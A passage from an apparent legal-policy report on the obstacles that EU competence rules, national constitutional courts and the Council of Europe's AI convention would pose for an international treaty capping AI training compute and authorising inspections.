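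The Union could enlarge its exclusive power by legislating first. If it capped commercial training runs across Europe, an international cap would affect those common rules, and member states could no longer agree to one separately. But the Union would need to show a genuine link to the internal market, for example that different national caps would distort competition. In 2000 the Court struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help trade between member states.

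### Security, defence and criminal law

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act accordingly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Union could not rely on the act to promise China that the French army would limit its AI training runs.

EU law can still apply to private companies when the motive is security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law applied when Britain required telecom companies to give data to its intelligence agencies. The Union could therefore regulate a developer that sells the same model to banks and an army, even if it did so to prevent a security threat. Member states keep some freedom even in fields where the Union has exclusive power. In 2023 the Netherlands imposed its own export licences on advanced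 chip-making machines, using a public security exception in EU export law.

The Union can make agreements on foreign policy and defence, but normally only if every government in the Council agrees. Some treaties are not open to the Union. Only states can join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so the Union's member states would have to join a new protocol on autonomous weapons individually. If the United States and China opened an AI treaty only to states, the member states would have to join on the Union's behalf, even where the Union's power was exclusive.

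Criminal penalties are harder for the Union to promise than commercial rules. The Union can require member states to punish certain conduct when this is essential to enforce a policy it has already harmonised. But Denmark does not take part in such criminal laws, and Ireland chooses whether to. A treaty that required prison sentences for illegal training runs would probably need separate arrangements for both countries.

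### From mandate to ratification

Article 218 sets out the procedure for most Union agreements. The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, authorises them and can give the negotiator instructions. This body is separate from the Council of Europe, which produced the AI convention. Once there is a text, the Council of the European Union authorises signature and can apply the agreement provisionally. It then needs the European Parliament's consent if the agreement covers a field where Parliament is an equal lawmaker, such as the internal market. Finally, the Council adopts a decision concluding the agreement, and the Union ratifies it.

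| Step | Who decides | Date for the AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to negotiate | Council | 21 November 2022 |
| Signature | Council | Decision on 28 August 2024, signature on 5 September |
| Consent | European Parliament | 11 March 2026 |
| Conclusion | Council | 21 April 2026 |
| Ratification | The Union, by depositing a formal document | 15 May 2026 |

The Council usually acts by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population, so no single government can block an ordinary agreement. Parliament can refuse consent but cannot rewrite the text. In 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39, after the Union and 22 member states had signed it.

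Before the Union concludes an agreement, any member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states change the EU treaties. *The Opinion procedure under Article 218(11) TFEU* (Cremona 2020) explains that the procedure is meant to prevent the complications of a ruling after the agreement is concluded. American federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so a foreign government can get an earlier and clearer answer about European law than about American law.

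Article 218 also accommodates changing rules fairly well. The Council can authorise the Commission in advance to accept amendments that a treaty body adopts through a simplified procedure. The Commission can already adjust the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, but Parliament and the Council then have at least three months to object. A similar arrangement for a training cap would be quicker than new legislation, but too slow for the immediate changes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft provides for.

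### How the Union joined the AI convention

The Council authorised the EU to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, with 24 governments in favour and three abstaining. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2218* (2024) rests on Article 114, the internal market power that also supports most of the AI Act, and on the signature procedure in Article 218. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council then adopted the final decision from a list of items that ministers normally approve without debate.

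The process took three and a half years, including twenty months between signature and ratification, even though the convention required little new law.

When it ratified, the Union declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) confirms that the Union will implement the convention exclusively through that act and other relevant EU law. The Union had domestic rules in place before it ratified the convention, as the United States did with the Kigali Amendment.

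The convention could still restrict later changes to the AI Act. The Union's agreements bind its institutions and member states, and the Court of Justice ranks them above EU legislation but below the EU treaties. Unlike an American statute, an EU statute therefore cannot override an older international agreement. However, the Court would strike down a weakened AI Act only if the convention's provisions were precise enough to apply, and many are broad principles.

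Voting rights are still a difficulty. Treaties that admit the Union often give it as many votes as it has member states that are also parties, but no member state has joined this convention. The Union wants 27 votes in the convention's conference of the parties. If it fails to get them, the Council wants the Commission to propose that member states join as well, a fallback France insisted on in 2024. Member states may therefore become parties even though the Union has exclusive competence.

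### Mixed agreements and the Canadian trade deal

A mixed agreement is one that both the Union and its member states join. They must use this form if only the member states have power over part of what the agreement covers. If the Union and the member states share power over the subject, the Council can choose between a mixed agreement and letting the Union act alone. National governments often prefer the mixed form because it keeps their own seats and gives their parliaments a vote.

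In October 2016 a Belgian region delayed the signing of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada. Wallonia, which has about 3.6 million people, could block Belgium's signature because Belgian regions have treaty powers of their own. Walloon politicians objected to tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. On 27 October, the planned signing date, Belgium's governments reached a compromise that included asking the Court of Justice about the tribunals. The parties signed three days later.

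Most of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017. But HillNotes' *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025) explains that the rules on investment protection and the tribunals cannot apply until every member state ratifies the agreement. Nine had not done so in November 2026: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. On 30 November, Hungary's new government introduced a bill to ratify it, according to The Canadian Press' *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (2026). Ireland is close to ratifying, although its High Court is hearing a challenge to the tribunals.

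Member states guard this power closely. The Canadian Press' *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026) reports that the Union removed a line about the importance of ratification from a joint statement with Canada. Some governments, including ones that had already ratified the deal, CETA, thought the Commission should not tell members what to do. Jan Wouters, a law professor, told Canadian senators that the whole agreement could fall if one government gave notice that it could not ratify. Canada's ambassador considered that highly unlikely, and the case of Cyprus supports his view. The Cypriot parliament rejected CETA by 37 votes to 18 in 2020, but Cyprus never gave formal notice, and the agreement continued to apply.

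Provisional application works well for trade agreements because companies get most of the tariff cuts at once. It would help an AI treaty less if inspections had to wait until the treaty fully entered into force. The United States or China might accept a cap only because inspectors could check European data centres, and until inspections began it could not verify that Europe was complying.

### Avoiding 27 vetoes

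*Opinion 2/15* (2017), on a trade agreement with Singapore, suggests a way around the problem. The Commission wanted the Union to conclude the agreement alone. The Court of Justice found that the Union had exclusive power over nearly all of it, but not over investments that give no control of a company, such as small shareholdings, or over tribunals that would take investors' disputes away from national courts. The Union then split the text into a trade agreement, which it concluded alone and which entered into force in November 2019, and a mixed agreement on investment protection.

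In a 2017 case about international railways, the Court clarified that the Union may also act alone on shared matters if the Council has the necessary majority. In the Singapore opinion, it had referred to national participation partly because the Council had no such majority. A mixed agreement is therefore often a political choice, and a determined majority of governments could avoid one for most rules on AI companies.

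Even with a mixed agreement, the Union does not always have to wait for every member state to agree to be bound. Several member states refused to ratify the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, and Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the Council had to wait for all of them. In *Opinion 1/19* (2021), the Court held that the Council may wait in order to seek wider support, but may not make unanimity among member states a legal condition. The Union joined the convention in 2023, when six member states had not ratified it.

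The ruling would help an AI treaty if the treaty's text let the Union join for its own part before all the member states had joined. The Union's membership would not bind the remaining states on matters within their own powers. If Hungary refused to ratify a mixed treaty capping AI training, for instance, the Union could apply its rules to Hungarian companies, but Hungary's military laboratories would stay outside the agreement.

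### Outside bodies and the autonomy of EU law

The Court of Justice holds that it must have the last word on what EU law means. This principle, the autonomy of EU law, limits the powers the Union can give to international courts and agencies.

The EU treaties require the Union to join the European Convention on Human Rights. But the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the draft agreement for doing so in *Opinion 2/13* (2014). It objected, among other things, that the agreement could have required the European Court of Human Rights to decide how EU law divides responsibility between the Union and a member state. Negotiators did not settle on a revised draft until 2023.

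In *Opinion 1/17* (2019), which Belgium had requested under its compromise with Wallonia, the Court of Justice found CETA's tribunals compatible with EU law. The tribunals may interpret only CETA itself. When they have to consider EU law, they must treat it as a fact and follow the prevailing interpretation of European courts. They also cannot question the level of public protection that the Union has chosen democratically. If an investor sues, the Union decides whether it or a member state is the defendant.

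An international AI body could work within these limits. If it found that a company had exceeded a treaty's FLOP limit, it would be interpreting the treaty, not EU law. But if the treaty copied definitions from the AI Act and let an outside tribunal give binding rulings on them, those rulings could influence how European judges read the act. The Court rejected the first plan for a European Economic Area court in 1991 partly for this reason. An AI treaty should also follow CETA in letting the Union decide whether it or a member state answers for a breach, such as a refused inspection in France.

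The draft's power to change thresholds is harder to assess. An agreement cannot alter the essential character of the Union institutions' powers, and under the draft only the United States and China could veto a change. Europe's lawmakers would be giving two foreign governments lasting control over which models European companies may train. The Court has never considered an arrangement quite like this, but it would be much more likely to approve the draft if the Union had a vote and a right to reject new thresholds.

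The Court of Justice can also review whether an EU measure that carries out an outside body's decision violates individual rights. In *Kadi* (2008), it struck down an EU regulation as it applied to a Saudi businessman whose assets it froze, because he had no fair chance to challenge the measure. The Court did so even though the regulation carried out a decision of the UN Security Council. If an international body stopped a developer's training run, the developer could bring a similar case against the EU measure that enforced the decision.

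### Who would have to join for each obligation

| Obligation | Power over private companies | Likely form |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Shared, unless the Union first adopts its own cap | Mixed |
| Limits on research and model weights | Mostly the Union's for commercial releases; member states keep their own powers over research | Union-only for commercial weights, mixed for research |
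| Inspection of private facilities | Shared, and forced entry depends on national courts and police | Mixed |
| Binding decisions by an international body | Depends on what the body decides about | Mixed if it covers the whole draft |
| Incident notification | Mostly the Union's where the AI Act already requires reports | Union-only |

Member states remain responsible for military and intelligence systems, whatever the obligation. A treaty limited to those systems would not require the Union to take part. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise has only states as members.

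Incident notification is the easiest obligation for the Union to accept alone. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission, so the Union would mainly need rules for passing the information on. The Union could also accept limits on releasing the weights of commercial models, because the act regulates placing models on the market, even for free, and lets the Commission restrict or recall dangerous ones.

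A Union-only agreement is less suited to limits on AI research. Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Union action on research must not prevent member states from exercising their own powers, so the *ERTA* principle would rarely make the Union's power exclusive.

The nuclear precedent suggests that AI inspections could be delayed for years. The Additional Protocol on wider nuclear inspections needed the approval of both Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, and its member states. The parties signed it in September 1998, but it did not enter into force for the Union's fifteen members until April 2004. Negotiators could avoid part of that delay by splitting an AI treaty in two. Incident reports and commercial releases would go in a Union-only agreement, as the Singapore trade rules did, and the training cap and inspections would go in a mixed one.

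## Constitutional courts and the transfer of sovereign powers in Europe

Each member state of the European Union would have to ratify its own part of a mixed AI agreement, and in several states a court can stop the ratification. The usual ground is that the government is giving an outside body powers that the constitution reserves for national institutions.

A state carries out an ordinary treaty duty, such as a promise to cap AI training, through its own laws and officials. It transfers sovereign powers when it lets an outside body make decisions that take effect inside the country without a further national act, as EU regulations do.

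Vranes explains in *German Constitutional Foundations of, and Limitations to, EU Integration* that German lawyers usually understand sovereign powers as the state's power to regulate legal relationships by legislating, administering and judging. The word "transfer" is slightly misleading, because the state gives up only its exclusive control over the power.

### Germany's four articles

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), the country's constitution, has different rules for different kinds of treaty:

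- Article 59(2) requires a statute to approve important treaties, usually by simple majority.
- Article 24(1) lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by ordinary statute.
- Article 23(1) covers the European Union. A transfer needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder. If it changes the constitution in substance, it needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat.
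- Article 79(3) protects human dignity and the core of democracy, the rule of law, the social state and federalism. No majority can amend these.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) applied these limits to the Lisbon Treaty, which extended the Union's powers. The court found the treaty itself compatible with the Basic Law, but held that member states must keep enough political room to shape economic, cultural and social life. It also stopped ratification until parliament passed a law strengthening its own role in EU decisions, which parliament did within three months.

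Later rulings made the limits more specific. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 23 June 2021* lists transfers that could violate the core of democracy. They include letting an outside body decide the extent of its own powers, giving it blanket authorisation without safeguards, and taking away the Bundestag's overall control of the budget.

### The patent court case

European companies long had to defend their patents country by country. In February 2013, EU member states signed an agreement to create a Unified Patent Court with exclusive power over many of these disputes. Its judgments would be enforceable in every participating state. The agreement could not take effect without Germany, one of the three countries with the most patents.

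The Bundestag unanimously approved the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court in March 2017, but only about 35 members were present. Two-thirds of the Bundestag would have been at least 420 members, according to JD Supra. On 31 March, a private citizen filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that approving the agreement amounted to amending the constitution (Musmann, Hilge and Klopschinski, 2020, *The German Law Ratifying the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*). The judges asked the federal president not to sign the statute while they considered the case, which took almost three years.

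In March 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the statute void by five votes to three. Its *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020) summarises the reasoning. The majority first decided that Article 23 applied rather than Article 24, because the agreement was closely tied to the European Union. Only member states could join, the new court had to apply EU law, and the project replaced one that had failed to win enough support within the EU system.

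Article 92 of the Basic Law gives judicial power to German courts. The majority held that moving some of that power to an outside court changed the constitution in substance, even though its text stayed the same. The statute therefore needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag. Any voter could bring a complaint that it lacked this majority, because a state cannot easily take back powers it has transferred, and citizens would be subject to an authority that lacked proper democratic approval.

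The three dissenting judges replied that a procedural mistake does not violate anyone's right to vote. They predicted that parliament would now seek a two-thirds majority for almost any treaty closely related to EU law, including those it could previously have approved by ordinary statute under Article 24.

Von Luckner (2022), in *The End of Satellite Treaty Law as We Know It*, adds that the majority's reading of the EU treaties conflicts with an earlier opinion of the EU's Court of Justice, which said the treaties did not prevent a patent court based on an international agreement. He also thinks that one of about 60 million German voters will almost certainly challenge any similar treaty.

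The next vote supported that prediction. Both chambers approved the agreement again in late 2020, this time with two-thirds majorities, and opponents immediately filed two more complaints. The president again waited to sign the statute. In June 2021 the judges refused to block it because the complainants had not shown how the agreement could violate their rights. Germany ratified in February 2023, and the patent court opened that June. Britain had ratified in 2018 but withdrew during the delay, after leaving the European Union.

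The same judges let the EU's trade agreement with Canada, CETA, go ahead. In October 2016 they refused to stop the German government from supporting its signature, but set conditions, including that Germany be able to end the agreement's provisional application and that the joint committee running the agreement be under enough democratic control. The parliamentary group of Die Linke, a left-wing party, argued that the government should have opposed provisional application altogether. The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) rejected that case and the other remaining challenges, and Germany has since ratified the agreement.

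### France and the "essential conditions"

The French Constitutional Council can review a treaty before ratification if the president, the prime minister, the head of either house of parliament or sixty members of one house ask it to. Under the test set out in the Council's *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999*, France must amend its constitution before ratifying a treaty that contains a clause contrary to the constitution, threatens constitutional rights, or undermines the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. The Council has never fully defined these essential conditions, so governments have to infer them from its decisions.

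France signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in July 1998. The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 98-408 DC of 22 January 1999* (1999) found that the statute conflicted with the constitution in three ways. It did not respect the immunities of the president, ministers and members of parliament. It could force France to surrender a suspect protected by a French amnesty or limitation period. It also let the court's prosecutor question people and examine public places in France without French officials present. The Council objected to this even though the prosecutor could not use force.

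The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi constitutionnelle* (1999) proposed adding a single sentence to the constitution, Article 53-2, instead of rewriting each affected article. It allows France to recognise the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court as the 1998 treaty provides. The amendment became law in July 1999, and France ratified the treaty in June 2000.

Two later decisions help explain what the Council considers essential. In 2004 it required an amendment for parts of a proposed constitution for Europe, including those that replaced unanimous decisions with majority votes on matters central to sovereignty, because France would have lost its power to block such decisions. In 2005 it required an amendment for a UN protocol against the death penalty because the protocol had no withdrawal clause. Parliament wrote the ban into the French constitution in February 2007, according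 to an Assemblée nationale report.

The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2017-749 DC of 31 July 2017* (2017) approved CETA without requiring a constitutional amendment. The agreement's tribunals can order a state to pay an investor or return property, but cannot annul or suspend the state's measures. For the parts within the Union's exclusive powers, the Council applied a lighter test, checking only that they did not conflict with France's constitutional identity. Cadilhac and Rapoport (2018) note in *“In Between Seats”… The Conseil constitutionnel and the CETA* that the Council took more than five months to rule, although observers had expected a decision within one month.

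### Ireland, where voters decide

In *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987), the economist Raymond Crotty challenged the Single European Act, a treaty that revised the European Community's rules. The Irish Supreme Court accepted most of it, but ruled three to two against a section on foreign policy. The section committed governments to consult one another and try to reach common positions. The majority thought this gave up too much of the state's freedom to form its own policy, even though the section created no body with power over Ireland. Ireland then had to amend its constitution to ratify the treaty, and every amendment needs a referendum. Voters approved the amendment in May 1987, and the treaty took effect in July, six months late.

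The court has since read *Crotty* more narrowly. In 2012 it let Ireland join the eurozone's rescue fund without a referendum, reasoning that the government had committed itself to a defined policy and had not given away the power to make policy.

*Costello v. Government of Ireland* (2022) concerned CETA's investor tribunals. Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of parliament in the governing coalition, argued that ratifying CETA would require a referendum. The Supreme Court ruled for him four to three. The majority accepted that the tribunals would administer justice, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Supreme Court Blocks Ireland Ratifying CETA* (2023). The Irish constitution reserves that task for courts and judges appointed under its own rules.

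Such cases can involve large sums. Hogan (2022), one of the majority judgments in *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, gives the example of a Swedish energy company that claimed about €4.7 billion from Germany over its decision to abandon nuclear power. The company settled for €1.4 billion. Hogan's main objection was that the Irish High Court would have to enforce a tribunal's award almost automatically, even one that violated basic principles of the Irish constitution.

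He therefore suggested a way to ratify without a referendum. Parliament could amend the Arbitration Act to let the High Court refuse to enforce an award that materially compromised Ireland's constitutional identity or its duties under EU law. Six of the seven judges accepted this solution (Transnational Dispute Management, *Costello v The Government of Ireland*, 2022). Justice Charleton disagreed, writing in a passage quoted by The Independent that such a law would contradict CETA and that Ireland would also need a protocol to the treaty.

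Charleton had identified a real difficulty, since an Irish court that refused to enforce a valid award could put the state in breach of CETA. The ruling is also hard to apply to other treaties because, as Doyle points out in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty*, each of the seven judges wrote separately and the majority changed from one issue to the next.

### Denmark's five-sixths rule

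Section 20 of the Danish constitution lets a five-sixths majority of parliament (150 of 179 members) give powers of the Danish authorities to an international body. If a bill wins only an ordinary majority, the government can put it to a referendum. The bill then fails only if a majority of those voting, and at least 30 percent of the electorate, vote against it.

In May 2014, for example, Denmark held a referendum on the Unified Patent Court agreement because two parties that opposed it together had enough seats to prevent a five-sixths majority. About 62 percent voted in favour.

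Danish judges have been less of an obstacle. In *Carlsen v. Rasmussen* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Danish membership of the European Union under the Maastricht Treaty. It held that a statute transferring powers to an international organisation must specify those powers, though it may do so in broad terms, and may not let the organisation determine its own powers.

### A body that stops training runs and one that advises

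An AI treaty could create a body whose orders to stop a training run bind companies immediately, or one that can only recommend that a government stop the run.

| Country | The body can stop a private run | The body only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary statute if the treaty is separate from the EU; two-thirds if it is closely tied to it | No transfer; ordinary approval |
| France | Constitutional amendment very likely | No amendment |
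| Ireland | Referendum, unless an Irish court can refuse to enforce the order | Usually no referendum |
| Denmark | Five-sixths of parliament, or a referendum | No transfer; ordinary approval |

The power to recommend raises few constitutional problems because the national government still decides. Ireland is a partial exception, because a challenger could rely on *Crotty* if the treaty also required governments to agree on a common AI policy towards other countries.

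The argument that the power to stop a company's work requires a special majority or a constitutional amendment has three premises: it is a sovereign power, the treaty would transfer it, and European constitutions allow such a transfer only by an exceptional procedure.

The first premise holds even if the body would only apply a cap that national parliaments had already approved. The patent court also applies existing law, and the German judges still treated its work as an exercise of sovereign power.

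Whether an AI treaty would transfer sovereign powers depends on its design. If the treaty body sent its order to the national government, which then had to issue its own order to the company, the treaty would impose an ordinary duty on the state. Most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty works this way, because it obliges states to stop prohibited training runs. But the draft also gives foreign inspectors the power to approve mid-sized runs, which is closer to a transfer of sovereign powers.

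A national order may not be enough if officials can never refuse to issue it. The Irish majority objected to CETA because enforcement was almost automatic, and most of the judges accepted Hogan's solution because it gave an Irish court a real choice. An AI treaty could include a similar safeguard, but other members would worry that a national judge might protect a favoured developer. They could accept narrow grounds for refusal, such as a serious violation of fundamental rights, and a deadline of a few days for the judge to decide.

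The third premise is wrong for some countries. The Netherlands, for example, would normally need only ordinary parliamentary approval. In Germany, a treaty led by the United States and China would have much weaker ties to the European Union than the patent court does, so Article 24 would probably apply. Von Luckner likewise expects an ordinary statute to suffice for treaties that clearly fall outside EU powers and do not use EU institutions.

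In 1984 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the deployment of American nuclear missiles. It held that the ordinary statute approving Germany's NATO membership was a sufficient basis for leaving the decision to launch them to the American president. Stopping an AI training run in Germany is a less serious decision, so a treaty that transfers that power arguably should not need a larger majority than an ordinary statute does.

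But a German government could not fully rely on this. If the European Union also joined the AI treaty and enforced it through the AI Act, opponents would argue that the treaty was closely tied to the Union. Seeking a two-thirds majority would be safer but politically difficult. In the Bundestag elected in February 2025, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together won 413 of the 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds.

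The French and Irish constitutions make an exception for European integration, which could help if the EU joined an AI treaty without its member states. The Irish constitution protects acts that EU membership makes necessary, and Hogan wrote that he would have rejected Costello's appeal if membership had made ratifying CETA necessary. It did not, because CETA needed each member state's consent. A training cap would probably need that consent too, since the EU's powers over training are not exclusive.

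The argument is therefore convincing for France, Ireland and Denmark, but usually not for Germany. In France, the draft's lack of a veto would be a particular problem. Allowing foreign inspectors to work unaccompanied would also be open to the objection raised in 1999, though the treaty could avoid it by requiring a French official to attend.

A power to change thresholds could raise constitutional objections even if the treaty created no power to stop individual training runs. Hogan objected that CETA's joint committee could issue binding interpretations that would in effect amend the agreement without a vote in the Irish parliament. The same objection could be made to the power of the draft's technical body to change which research is banned. In Germany and Denmark, opponents could argue that the body was determining the extent of its own powers.

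### Do these courts defeat treaties or delay them?

A supporter of an AI treaty could reply that European courts mostly delay treaties. In four of the eleven disputes described here, the court allowed the treaty to proceed: the German and French challenges to CETA, the Irish case on the rescue fund and the Danish case on Maastricht. In the other seven, the court required a further step before ratification. This count treats the two German patent rulings as one dispute and the German CETA rulings as another.

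| Treaty and country | Time lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Single European Act, Ireland | 6 months | Ratified after a referendum |
| International Criminal Court, France | Almost 6 months until the amendment | Ratified |
| Constitution for Europe, France | Over 3 months until the amendment | Voters rejected the treaty in May 2005 |
| Death penalty protocol, France | 16 months until the amendment | Ratified |
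| Lisbon Treaty, Germany | 3 months | Ratified |
| Unified Patent Court, Germany | Over 4 years between the first vote and a valid statute | Ratified |
| CETA, Ireland | Over 4 years so far | Not yet ratified |

Five of the seven treaties survived, French voters defeated one, and Ireland is close to ratifying the last. This supports the reply, but the sample understates how much of an obstacle courts can be. Governments seldom sign treaties they expect their constitution to block, and large parties supported most of these seven. Examples from other countries are less encouraging. Hungary's constitutional court also ruled against the patent agreement, according to von Luckner, and Hungary was not a member when the patent court opened.

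Delay would also harm a training cap more than it would a patent court. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the institute's draft, after a delay as long as Germany's, developers could do with 10^24 FLOP what originally took about 10^26, so a cap set at signature would be far too high by the time it took effect.

Review before ratification can keep Germany from becoming bound by obligations that its constitution forbids it to perform, which is why its Federal Constitutional Court accepts complaints at that stage. Governments can also reduce the delay. The French president can refer a treaty to the Constitutional Council as soon as France has signed it. A German government that has the votes can seek a two-thirds majority at the first attempt and make sure that enough members attend.

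## How domestic law shaped the Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and many of its clauses deal with domestic limits on what governments can promise. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, through measures on subjects such as transparency, discrimination, privacy and legal remedies.

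The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the text with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. They chose a framework convention, which sets out principles and leaves the details to each party. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to the expectation in a 2020 feasibility study that more states would accept a less detailed treaty.

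The Council of Europe keeps negotiating positions confidential, so it is hard to establish which governments wanted each clause. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a press report that the United States asked for closed drafting sessions to keep those positions from becoming public. The available evidence comes from published drafts, leaked comments, press reports and interviews.

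### How the convention covers private companies

Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts". When it signs or ratifies, each government must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that a party may not need new legislation and that voluntary measures can count.

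Early drafts were stricter. Stoyanova found that the first two, published in June 2022 and February 2023, covered both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to human review. The July 2023 draft dropped both features. In December 2023 the negotiators still had three competing versions of the article (Council of Europe, 2023).

The United States wanted the convention to cover private companies only if their government opted in. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, proposed covering them by default and letting governments opt out only for a limited time. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* concludes that the American approach won. Although the United States had no vote, it threatened, together with Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain, not to sign a convention that applied to private companies, according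 to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*.

Part of the reason for the American position was constitutional. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on interviews, reports that American officials did not want to act before Congress, which was still debating how to regulate AI. The Biden administration could act only within existing law, so it would have needed Congress to pass a statute to fulfill a promise to regulate companies.

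But the Constitution did not prevent the United States from accepting a stricter clause. Congress has ample power over interstate commerce, and the president could have waited for Congress to pass a statute before ratifying, as happened with the Genocide Convention. Hoxtell's explanation concerns policy and gaps in existing law, not free speech or property rights. The trade association SIIA and two other American technology groups made an openly political argument in a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, warning against surrendering regulatory authority to an unelected European body. That fear had little basis in the convention's text, which creates no international regulator.

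The coalition's membership also suggests that politics mattered more than constitutional law. Britain and Japan made the same threat as the United States, even though their parliaments can regulate AI companies by ordinary statute.

Only three parties or signatories have made declarations about companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. An American president could also choose other measures, relying on existing statutes and voluntary commitments.

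### Security, defence and research

Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention's scope. The drafters took these words from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. The exclusion therefore reflects a legal limit on the organisation that applies whatever its members' constitutions allow.

The national security clause, Article 3(2), is less absolute. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The National Law Review article reports that the Commission sought exclusions for security, defence, law enforcement and research to match the AI Act. The Commission had a constitutional reason to seek the security exclusion, because the EU treaties leave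 national security to the member states. The United States had no equivalent obstacle and has accepted treaty limits on its security agencies before, for example in the UN Convention against Torture.

Some versions of the exclusion in the December 2023 draft covered only "essential" national security interests. The final text omits that word, which widens the exclusion. But the negotiators also rejected a version that would have protected any measures a party "determines are necessary" for its security.

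In September 2022, Japan questioned whether anyone could separate military from civilian AI at the design stage, since the same system can serve both purposes (Council of Europe, *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft*, 2022). Under the explanatory report, the convention still covers such a system to the extent that its intended uses go beyond national security. That test works for a government's decision to use a chatbot in a benefits office but is hard to apply to the training of a general model that both banks and armies will use.

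The convention still covers ordinary police work, so the Commission did not get everything it wanted, but it did get an exclusion for research. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most large training runs would therefore fall outside the convention.

### Duties that depend on domestic law

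Article 6 requires each party to implement the convention's principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". Article 14 requires legal remedies only where a party's other international obligations do, and only if they are "consistent with its domestic legal system". Most of the other duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can rely on laws it already has.

This wording reduces the problem of treaties that need a statute. A government with adequate laws can ratify without asking its parliament for new ones, and according to the explanatory report, administrative measures may be enough. But the wording also makes it difficult for other parties to prove a breach.

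The explanatory report suggests that these references to domestic law matter only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does. That reading is hard to reconcile with Articles 6 and 14, which contain no such limit, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

The convention is also cautious about speech. Article 5(2) requires measures that "seek to protect" democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely. In December 2023 the negotiators were still considering a duty to protect people from "undue" influence or manipulation. An American statute with that aim could easily have violated the First Amendment. The final text omits that phrase, and the explanatory report says the article does not change existing standards on free expression, including those on political advertising. The drafts do not show who asked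 for the change, but it removed a serious difficulty for the United States.

### The clause for federal states

Article 33, the federal clause, has the clearest constitutional purpose. It lets a federal state accept obligations "consistent with its fundamental principles" on the division of power between its central government and its states or provinces. The convention must still apply to the central government, which must recommend the relevant provisions to the states or provinces and encourage them to act.

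According to the explanatory report, Article 33, the federal clause, exists because some central governments lack the constitutional power to carry out a treaty or to make their states adopt the necessary measures. This applies to Canada, because of its provinces, and to the United States, where the federal government cannot commandeer the states. The drafters cited the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention as a precedent, and the United States used that convention's federal clause when it ratified in 2006. The United States and Canada are therefore the most likely supporters of Article 33, though no published document confirms it. In the December 2023 draft, the article had only a heading and the words "to be drafted".

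Neither country invoked the clause when it signed, but both can still do so when they ratify. Article 34 prohibits all other reservations, so the US Senate could not repeat the free speech reservation it attached to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It could instead record an understanding that Article 5 requires no restriction on constitutionally protected speech. That would probably be enough, because the article is loosely worded.

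### The clause for EU members

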